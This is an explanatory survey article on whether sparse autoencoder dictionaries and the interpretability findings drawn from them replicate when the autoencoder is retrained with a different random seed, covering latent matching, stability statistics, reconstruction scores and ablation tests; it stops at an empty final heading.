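# Do interpretability findings survive retraining the sparse autoencoder?

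## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and what counts as replication

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model, to split them into parts that a person can interpret. At every layer, a language model represents each token of text as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Single entries are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a much longer list. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency.

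The full list of directions is the SAE's dictionary. One direction, together with its coefficient on each input, is a latent (many papers say "feature"). Researchers use dictionaries to detect concepts inside a model, change its output, trace how one layer affects the next and audit models for unwanted behaviour. This work often relies on a single trained dictionary. Retraining the SAE on the same activations with a different random seed produces a partly different dictionary, and only some conclusions drawn from the first will hold with the second.

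### How an SAE works

Let $h$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the SAE have $F$ latents, with $F$ normally much larger than $d$. The encoder turns the activation into coefficients, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximate activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ belongs to one latent and produces one score. The selection rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero and leaves a short list of positive coefficients, $z$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a latent's direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

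$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, which some SAEs do without, penalizes heavy use of latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the 512-entry activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They held every decoder column at unit length, so that the column carries only a direction and the coefficient carries the size.

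With sixteen times as many directions as dimensions, there are many ways to write the same vector. Sparsity narrows them down, but not to one. The loss has many local optima, and the starting weights influence which one a training run reaches.

The two most common selection rules differ in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score and relies on an L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients, to keep the number of active latents low. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the rest, so it needs no such penalty. Whether a latent is active under TopK therefore depends on the scores of the others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines public Pythia-70M SAEs in which 16 of 32,768 latents are active on each token. When a latent's score falls just below the TopK cutoff, its coefficient drops in one step from about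 the height of the cutoff to zero, whereas a ReLU coefficient shrinks smoothly to zero.

### What chance decides

A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary can change with its random starting weights or with the order of its training data, and a "training seed" may cover one or both. Most reseeding experiments vary only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues used the same data in the same order for every run, which they warn probably makes their dictionaries easier to match. Their results have not been tested with reshuffled data. Li trained one pair of SAEs with the same starting weights but different data orders. Attribution graphs, which estimate how latents at one layer affect latents at the next, lost nearly as much when transferred between those two runs as between runs with different starting weights. This result comes from one pair on one small model, but it gives no reason to assume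 that data order is harmless.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. Agreement between two SAEs in that collection may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

An evaluation seed, unlike a training seed, governs the random choices made when scoring an SAE that is already trained. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests of SAEBench, a standard evaluation suite, five times each on one fixed Gemma Scope SAE. One test trains a classifier to read a concept from a single latent. The classifier's accuracy averaged 0.722 with a standard deviation of 0.009. That standard deviation measures the noise of the test, and a retrained SAE could still score quite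 differently. To check this, Chanin trained four variants of another SAE design from three training seeds each. On the same single-latent test, a different variant ranked first for each seed.

Results also depend on the inputs used, and researchers can draw a fresh set of prompts or images while keeping the same SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), a separate paper on image models, scored its comparisons on 500 held-out images and then again on 500 fresh ones. A result that holds on both sets does not depend on a lucky sample. But if a paper uses only one SAE, its error bars leave out the variation between training runs, even if they are tight and cover thousands of prompts.

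### Pairing latents across dictionaries

Latents have no natural order. Shuffle the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way, and the SAE computes exactly the same function, so latent 500 in one run has no special relation to latent 500 in another. Anyone comparing two dictionaries must first pair their latents. The usual measure is the decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between two directions:

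$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

A one-to-one matching gives every latent its own partner, using a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. A nearest match takes the most similar latent in the other dictionary, so several latents may share a partner. Most studies then count a pair as the same latent when the cosine reaches 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Unrelated directions rarely reach this threshold because, in a space of several hundred dimensions, they are almost always close to perpendicular. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random and matched again, no pair reached the threshold.

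The choice between one-to-one and nearest matching matters little. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of common latents with both. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules select nearly identical sets, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The criteria for calling a latent shared, and the choice between a count and an average, deserve more attention. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared only if the encoder rows and the decoder columns, matched separately, lead to the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues look at the decoder alone. Extra conditions can only lower the count. Some papers report an average without a threshold, such as the mean cosine of matched pairs in *Position* by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025). An average of 0.8 could mean that every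 pair has a cosine of 0.8 and clears the 0.7 threshold, or that four fifths match perfectly and one fifth not at all. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average, a simple threshold count and the stricter encoder-and-decoder count side by side, which is sensible because the three can give very different impressions.

### How far dictionaries differ

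Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, the share fell to 30%. The proportion of latents without a counterpart falls only slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

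Some of the latents without a counterpart are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy in an automated test. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first latent.

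Gerasimov and colleagues asked how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents of which 64 are active per token. They then took one run as the anchor and, for each of its latents, computed the share of the other $N = 95$ runs that contain a close direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

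The mean of this reappearance rate was about 0.75. The average hides a split, since many latents recur in nearly every run, a smaller group recurs in almost none, and relatively few lie in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent unstable when it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs and stable when it reappears in at least 95%. Longer training reduces the unstable share early on and then stops helping much: after 10 billion tokens about 8% of latents were still unstable. (These carry less of the reconstruction than the stable ones do.)

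The difference between 30% and 75% does not establish that the problem has shrunk, because the two experiments differ in almost everything except the kind of quantity they report. The two figures are the same kind of quantity because the mean reappearance rate is the chance that a random latent has a counterpart in another random run. The 8% is the share of latents that almost never reappear, so it is not comparable with either figure, nor is it the remainder of either.

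| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Feedforward block | Residual stream (the vector passed from block to block) |
| Latents | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Matching | One-to-one, encoder and decoder must agree | Nearest match, decoder only |
| Runs | 2 | 96 |
| Result | 30% shared | Mean reappearance about 0.75 |

Both groups trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, which allows a closer comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues, who used a version of the model trained on deduplicated text, found that 57% of latents were stable at layer 7. Each stable latent recurs in at least 95% of runs, so any two runs must on average share at least 54% of their latents under the decoder-only rule. That is still more than the 42% Paulo and Belrose found, so model size and dictionary width can't explain the whole gap. The stricter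 matching rule and the different activations are the obvious remaining explanations, but neither paper isolates their effects.

The effect of dictionary width also varies across experiments, so there is no simple way to correct for it. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents rose from 10% to 47% when they doubled the width from about 32,000 to 65,000 latents. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% as the width rose from 16,384 to about 65,000.

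The number of active latents, $k$, has a more consistent effect. All three groups that varied $k$ within TopK SAEs found less agreement at higher $k$. Lim and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in both of two other runs. They report that 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, more than two thirds of the latents never fired, but even among those that did, about 16% were stable.

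Whether TopK is worse than ReLU in this respect is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that it is, even at matched sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues got a similar result on GPT-2. With roughly 60 active latents, a ReLU SAE had 81% stable latents and under 1% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. However, the ReLU SAE's reconstruction was poorer, explaining 83% of the variance where TopK explained 89%. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M. TopK was among the most consistent designs, with a mean matched cosine of about 0.80, while the standard ReLU SAE was less consistent because many of its latents were rarely active. The disagreement might come from their different model, their use of an average without a threshold, or their choice of the settings that gave each design its highest consistency. The selection rule seems to matter, but it is not yet clear which rule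 is more stable in general.

All of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, most of them far smaller, and much of it comes from 2026 preprints. It is unknown how dictionaries for the largest current models change when retrained with a different random seed.

### Four levels of replication

When the dictionary changes, a finding can replicate at some of four levels and fail at others, so asking only whether it replicates is too vague.

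The strictest standard for replication is finding the same latent, meaning that the second dictionary contains a latent that points in nearly the same direction and responds to the same inputs. For example, Paulo and Belrose report that two separately trained SAEs each had a latent for percent signs, with a similarity of 0.75 and almost interchangeable descriptions. Latents with similar directions usually have similar activations. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, the activations of stable latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90. But direction and activation are separate properties, so a claim about when a latent fires needs evidence from its activations.

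A result can also recur as the same group of latents, or the same subspace, even if no single latent recurs. Two pairs of axes can span the same plane without sharing an axis. Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this among their unstable latents, which rarely recurred individually but together occupied a region of activation space that the unstable latents of other runs also occupied.

Replication can also mean getting the same aggregate score, a number that describes the dictionary as a whole. Li trained eight pairs of SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, and at the earlier layer all eight SAEs left between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained. Those scores are practically identical, but between runs with different starting weights, only 20% of the directions in one dictionary could be fitted with a single direction from the other. Similar scores are therefore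 weak evidence that two SAEs have learned the same latents.

The last thing that can replicate is a statement about the model, which need not mention latents. Suppose a researcher concludes from one dictionary that Pythia-70M relies on information at layer 3 about whether the subject is singular or plural when it chooses a verb form. One latent might carry that information in the first dictionary, while in the second it might be spread over three. If interventions on both dictionaries support the conclusion, the statement has replicated even though the latent has not. If the researcher had instead claimed that the model stores the subject's number in one particular direction, the second dictionary would be evidence against that claim.

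## Why whole-dictionary scores can agree while latents differ

The standard scores for an SAE depend only on its reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Reconstruction error and explained variance compare $\hat{h}$ with the original activation $h$. Another common test measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when $\hat{h}$ replaces $h$. If a second dictionary produces the same reconstruction from different latents, all of these scores stay the same, but findings about individual latents may change.

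### A two-dimensional example

Take the activation $h = (1, 0.2)$. Dictionary A has the directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$, with coefficients 1 and 0.2. Dictionary B has the same axes turned by 45 degrees, $b_1 = (0.707, 0.707)$ and $b_2 = (0.707, -0.707)$, with coefficients 0.849 and 0.566. Both reconstruct $h$ exactly:

$$1\,a_1 + 0.2\,a_2 = (1, 0) + (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.2)$$

$$0.849\,b_1 + 0.566\,b_2 = (0.6, 0.6) + (0.4, -0.4) = (1, 0.2)$$

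Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error and the same number of active latents. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives a cosine of 0.707 each time, so all their latents count as shared under the usual matching test with a threshold of 0.7.

Removing a single latent shows the difference. The direction $a_1$ is equally close to $b_1$ and $b_2$, so a nearest-match rule could pick either. Removing $a_1$ subtracts $(1, 0)$ from the activation, while removing $b_1$ subtracts $(0.6, 0.6)$. The squared distance between the two removals is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, or 52% of the squared size of the first, compared with 100% for removing nothing. Matching $a_1$ to $b_2$ also gives an error of 0.52, because removing $b_2$ subtracts $(0.4, -0.4)$. But removing both latents subtracts $(1, 0.2)$ in both A and B, so the rest of the model receives the same input.

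Something similar happens with probes, the classifiers that predict a concept from latents. Suppose a concept is present exactly when the second entry of the activation exceeds 0.3, so it is absent from $h$ and present in the two other activations below.

| Activation | Concept | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | absent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.849 | 0.566 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | present | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.849 | 0.283 |
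| (1.2, 0.4) | present | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.131 | 0.566 |

With dictionary A, a probe needs only $a_2$, whose coefficient is 0.2 when the concept is absent and 0.4 when it is present. With dictionary B, no single latent is enough, because $b_1$ has the same coefficient for the first two activations and $b_2$ has the same coefficient for the first and third. A probe that uses both latents works equally well with either dictionary, because weights $u$ and $v$ on $a_1$ and $a_2$ give the same total as weights $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ on $b_1$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ on $b_2$.

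Because coefficients can't be negative, A and B are interchangeable only for activations that both can reconstruct, which in this example are those between 0 and 45 degrees from the first axis. A real dictionary has thousands of other latents to cover the remaining activations.

Sparsity can also break the tie. An L1 penalty adds up the coefficients, which gives 1.2 for A and 1.41 for B, so training with it would favour A on $h$. It would favour B on the activation $(1, 1)$, so the overall preference depends on which activations are common. A TopK rule with $k = 2$ favours neither dictionary on either activation. With $k = 1$ it would favour A on $h$, since keeping only the larger latent leaves a squared error of 0.04 in A and 0.32 in B. Tighter sparsity therefore leaves less freedom to rotate the axes. Gerasimov and colleagues offer this as the likely reason why TopK SAEs agree less across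 seeds as $k$ grows.

### An early observation with two seeds

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that scores barely depended on the seed. They trained SAEs at three layers of GPT-2 small with two seeds and a range of sparsity settings, then plotted the increase in next-token loss against the number of active latents. The curves from the two seeds overlapped, even though the seed changed both the starting weights and the text used for training and evaluation. Two seeds are too few to estimate how much scores vary, but the result is consistent with later ones.

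Besides standard SAEs, Braun and colleagues trained "end-to-end" SAEs, whose only training objective is to keep the model's output probabilities the same when the SAE's output replaces the activation. They are not trained to reconstruct the activation itself. Standard SAEs learned similar directions from both seeds, while end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. When the group added a penalty for changing the activations at later layers, the directions became similar again. Many dictionaries can satisfy an objective based only on the output equally well, and each further constraint rules some of them out.

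### Masking stable and unstable latents

Two trained dictionaries could score alike because the latents that differ between them contribute little to the score, or because those latents, though individually different, together cover the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested both possibilities on their GPT-2 SAEs, using their division of the latents into stable and unstable.

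To measure contribution, they set the coefficients of a random set $M$ of latents to zero and computed how much variance the remaining reconstruction $\hat{h}^{(-M)}$ still explained:

$$EV(M) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}^{(-M)} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over held-out tokens. They then put the masked reconstruction into the model and measured the change in next-token loss. Masking shortens the vector, which could itself increase the loss, so they ran each test twice, once with the masked vector unchanged and once with it rescaled to its original length.

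Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens on average against 0.44%. To allow for this, the group masked $4N$ unstable latents for every $N$ stable ones and repeated the draw ten times. By these averages, the unstable set fires about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable set, which biases the comparison towards a large effect for unstable latents (although stable latents more often reach very high coefficients). Even so, masking the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the next-token loss only modestly. Masking a quarter as many stable latents worsened both measures much more.

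Whole-dictionary scores agree in good part because the latents that account for most of the reconstruction recur from run to run, and those that don't recur have little weight in the average.

However, an average over tokens can't show that a latent is unimportant. If a latent fires on 0.18% of tokens and removing it raises the loss by 1 on each of them, the average loss rises by only 0.0018. A latent that determines how a model responds to one unusual kind of request could fire far less often than that, and neither of these tests would detect its removal. The experiment also averages over random sets of latents, so a few influential unstable latents could go unnoticed among many that have no effect.

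Differences between individual latents matter because the unstable ones are often rare and specific. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples of text that activate it. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of the descriptions of stable ones. One unstable latent, for example, activates on words that start with "Tor". Most such latents probably matter little, but an auditor may be looking for this kind of narrow trigger.

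Explained variance is also a weak measure of importance because a direction can account for much of the variance and hardly affect what the model does. Braun and colleagues found that this was true of the direction of greatest variance in activations before layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When they replaced each activation's component in that direction with the component from an unrelated input, at every position except the first, the model's output probabilities changed less than when they did the same for any of the next 29 directions. The standard SAE had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve both the output and later activations had 2. Losing those 593 latents would increase reconstruction error even if the model's behaviour stayed almost the same. The next-token test avoids this problem, but its score is still an average.

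### A shared region with different axes

To check whether unstable latents from different runs cover the same part of activation space, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions they occupy. They collected the directions of a group of latents into a matrix and took its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how strongly the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank turns these values into a count of dimensions:

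$$ER = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is $r$ if the directions spread evenly over $r$ dimensions, and close to 1 if they nearly all line up. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was roughly 500 for unstable latents (65% of 768) and 620 for stable ones (81%).

Unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller region than stable ones, though that region is still not small. The axes in the worked example turn within a plane, but in GPT-2 they can turn within something closer to 500 dimensions, so two runs can differ in far more ways.

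The group then tested whether the region itself recurs. They took the $r$ main axes of the unstable directions in run $a$ and computed how much of the unstable directions in run $s$ lies within the space those axes span:

$$EV^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P^{(a)}_r X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}$$

The columns of $X^{(s)}$ are the unstable directions of run $s$, and $P^{(a)}_r$ projects them onto $r$ axes from run $a$. The share captured by $r$ randomly chosen axes would average $r/768$, and with all 768 axes the share is always 1. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the share captured by another run's axes with the share captured by the run's own axes. Averaged over pairs among 96 runs, the other run's axes captured nearly as much.

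That test alone doesn't establish that the region belongs to the unstable latents in particular, since stable directions might fill much of it too. In a second test, the group trained a linear classifier to tell unstable latents from all others using only their directions. The classifier did about as well on a different run as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) levelling off near 0.7. The separation is far from perfect, but unstable latents do tend to lie in particular regions, and those regions are the same from run to run.

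Nobody knows GPT-2's true directions, if it has any, so Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with known directions. They chose 100 directions in 32 dimensions, confining 20 to a single plane and leaving the other 80 unconstrained. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs trained from several seeds recovered the 80 unconstrained directions almost perfectly. Latents in the confined group reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs and matched the true directions poorly, even though the space they spanned was clearly more similar across runs than expected by chance.

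This shows that crowding many directions into few dimensions is enough to produce latents that don't recur. But the learned latents probably differ by more than a rotation within the plane. If four directions are spread evenly around a plane, every other direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them. So if the SAEs had placed most of the 20 latents around the plane, nearly all would have had a counterpart at the 0.7 threshold. Only a quarter did, which suggests that many point partly out of the plane.

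A follow-up on the same data shows why training doesn't correct the error. The group picked activations where exactly one unstable latent was active and added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution. If the other latents are right, what results is close to one of the true confined directions. Grouping these vectors into clusters recovered part of the confined set. The group then fixed the improved directions in place and retrained the encoder, but the SAE explained no more variance than before. Directions closer to the truth brought no improvement in the score, so training had no reason to move towards them. (The method relies on knowing how many confined directions there are, so it doesn't carry over directly to a language model.)

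Gerasimov and colleagues say this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but they don't claim that it accounts for all of them. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a theoretical study of the training objective, proposes another possible mechanism. In its model, each latent the SAE learns changes what is left to reconstruct, and therefore which latent is worth adding next. So two runs that start differently can learn different sequences of latents and end with different dictionaries, even with unlimited data. The two mechanisms are compatible, and no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes in a real model.

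### Reconstruction settles before directions do

Dictionaries can also differ because training stopped too early, and a good reconstruction score doesn't rule this out. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, trained three SAEs per network and found a mean matched cosine of about 0.35. It interprets the low figure as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions of the same space. That may be right, but 0.35 is hard to judge without knowing what two unrelated dictionaries would score.

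Unrelated dictionaries score above zero because each latent is matched with the most similar of many candidates. For $F$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the best cosine is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F / d}$. This is about 0.16 for 16,384 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and about 0.3 for only a few hundred latents in 128 dimensions.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a study from an ICML 2026 workshop, compares every similarity score with a random baseline. (The same abstract also appears under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two titles count as one piece of evidence.) In runs with limited compute that reuse a stored set of activations, reconstruction can look converged while the similarity between two runs' decoder directions is still within 1.5% of the baseline, so by that measure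 the two dictionaries are hardly more alike than random ones. Longer training brings the directions closer together, but agreement about when latents fire and what they do improves more slowly.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports the same effect in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline. A dictionary saved when the loss stopped improving would have scored well even though its directions had barely begun to settle.

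High similarity can also be misleading. Liu found that resetting latents that had stopped firing, a common training technique, raised similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but similarity then fell below that of runs without resets. Such early agreement comes from the training procedure and has little to do with structure in the model.

Unfinished training can't fully explain why latents differ, since Gerasimov and colleagues still found unstable latents in their longest runs. But a low match rate may still result from unfinished training, and a flat loss curve is poor evidence that the SAEs trained for long enough.

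Random directions can do well on several scores. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of vectors that summarize satellite data about places. Its control used 1,024 frozen random directions. With only 16 of them at a time, the control explained 78% of the variance in AlphaEarth, more than the 70% explained by the 16 directions of greatest variance. On Tessera, though, the control left about 47% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.4% for the trained SAE. In a similar control that Li ran on an image model, frozen random directions left 18.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.5% for trained SAEs, and needed about twice as many active latents.

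Reconstruction scores usually distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one, but they are much worse at distinguishing between two trained dictionaries. In the satellite study, changing the seed moved the explained variance by less than 0.01, and the unexplained share in Li's five SAEs ranged only from 10.4% to 10.5%.

Scores aimed at interpretability may not even separate trained SAEs from partly random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were partly random. The trained SAEs scored 0.90 for interpretability and the partly random ones 0.87. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour. In a separate test on artificial data, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true directions.

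Language models show the same gap when the amount of training data varies. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on as few as 5 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, reconstruction and several benchmark scores came close to the reference early on, while others went up and down with no clear trend. The share of shared latents, under the strict rule that both encoder and decoder must match, grew far more slowly:

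| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Despite the low figures, the small-data SAEs learned some related latents. With 5 million tokens of training data, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for two thirds of latents in the BatchTopK SAE (a TopK variant that limits active latents across a whole batch of tokens). Most latents therefore had a recognizable counterpart, but its direction was still far off, with a mean decoder cosine of 0.45.

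These runs vary the data, so they don't measure the effect of the seed alone. They may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if each run had started from its own random weights. If the runs did share starting weights, runs with fresh seeds would probably have even fewer latents in common than the table shows.

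## Removing a latent and removing its counterpart

To find out what a latent does, researchers often ablate it by removing its contribution from the activation, then run the rest of the model and measure how the output changes. If the result is a fact about the model, ablating the matching latent in an autoencoder trained with another seed should change the output in nearly the same way. A high cosine similarity between the two latents' decoder vectors doesn't guarantee this, because their coefficients may still differ.

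Li tested this directly in the paper on image models, using DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone, and SigLIP, which Google trained on images paired with text. Both models divide an image into a grid of patches and represent each patch as a vector, which twelve successive blocks refine. An SAE splits these vectors into latents just as it does the vectors for text tokens.

### How the test works

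The test uses a latent from one SAE and its match from another SAE trained on the same layer, paired one-to-one by decoder cosine similarity. The later layers of the image model run three times: on the unchanged activations, with the latent's contribution subtracted from every vector, and with the match's contribution subtracted instead. The second SAE computes its own coefficients, so subtracting the match's contribution only changes the patches where the match is active.

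Let $\delta$ be the change in the model's final output when Li ablates the latent, and $\delta'$ the change when Li ablates the match. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where both sums run over all vectors of all test images. Identical effects give an error of 0, and a match whose removal changes nothing gives an error of 1. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, a bound that Li fixed before scoring the main settings.

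The bound allows two effects of equal size to differ in direction by up to about 29 degrees. If the effects have the same direction, the match's effect can be between half and one and a half times as large as the original latent's. The dictionaries turned by 45 degrees in the earlier two-dimensional example gave an error of 0.52, so they would fail if the later layers left the activation unchanged. The result can also depend on which SAE comes first. A match with half the original latent's effect just passes, but starting from the weaker latent gives an error of 1, which fails.

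Li ran the test in three settings, with five SAEs in each. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the training data. The SAEs use ReLU with an L1 penalty and were trained on 4,000 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each latent with its match in each of the other four, which gives $5 \times 128 \times 4 = 2{,}560$ pairs per setting. Li then scored the pairs on 500 other COCO photographs. Li used a separate setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 latents, to develop the test and excluded it from the main comparisons.

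### How many pairs pass

Li calls a match strong if both the decoder cosine and the cosine between the two encoder rows exceed 0.7. This is slightly looser than Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

| | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per vector | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Strong matches, of 2,560 pairs | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
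| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Share of strong matches that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Latents that pass with all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

Every pair that passed was a strong match, but many strong matches failed, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2 layer 6. In these settings, counting strong matches therefore overestimates how many ablation results would survive a change of seed, modestly at DINOv2 layer 11 and by a large amount at layer 6.

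The pass rate at DINOv2 layer 11 is nearly six times the rate at layer 6. Most of that difference arises because layer 11 has about four times as many strong matches. Its strong matches are also about one and a half times as likely to pass.

The development setting, where about 41% of pairs passed, helps narrow down the cause. The pass rate was 70% with a dictionary half as large at the same layer, and 12% at layer 6 with the same width. But the number of active latents also varies, and the layer 6 SAEs are by far the densest, so Li's design can't separate the effect of layer from the effect of density. The pattern fits the lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in larger and denser SAEs.

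At DINOv2 layer 6, 7.5% of pairs pass at a bound of 0.1 and only 16.3% pass at 0.5, so most of the failures aren't near misses. Many pairs still failed when Li compared only the single vector that classifiers typically use for the whole image, instead of every patch. Between 13% and 69% of pairs passed that comparison.

The passes are concentrated in certain latents. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 latents pass with all four other SAEs, whereas fewer than one would if the passes were spread at random over the sample. The count is 211 at SigLIP layer 11, where about 19 would be expected at random, and 368 at DINOv2 layer 11, where about 153 would be. Whether an ablation carries over therefore depends heavily on the latent, which resembles the split between stable and unstable latents in the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues. For any one SAE, the latents that pass with all four others differ by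 at most three from those selected for having the highest cosines across seeds.

### Controls

Li ran three controls to check how often unrelated latents pass. In one, the second SAE had frozen random directions and learned only its encoder, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In another, Li trained the second SAE on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. One of 2,560 pairs passed at DINOv2 layer 11 and none at SigLIP layer 11. Li did not train such SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6.

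The remaining control, which Li added after seeing the main results, is the most informative because it keeps the trained SAEs and changes only the pairing. It pairs each latent with the match of another latent from the same SAE. None of these 4,608 pairs passed, while the same latents with their own matches passed 54, 230 and 356 times out of 512 in the three settings.

Li also checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. One copy kept every decoder direction but paired it with the encoder row and bias of a different latent. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed. Another copy reordered and rescaled the latents without changing what they contribute, and all 640 pairs passed.

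A shared label may be as poor a guide as a shared direction to whether ablating two latents has the same effect. Li tried to name latents after the type of object they mostly fired on, such as a person or a car, and planned to check whether passing pairs kept their names. More than nine in ten latents got no name, so Li could not make the comparison. Among the few pairs in which both latents had names, the names agreed in all 201 that passed, but also in 29 of the 30 that failed. In this small and unusual sample, a shared name was almost no help in telling passing pairs from failing ones.

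### Replacing one latent with several

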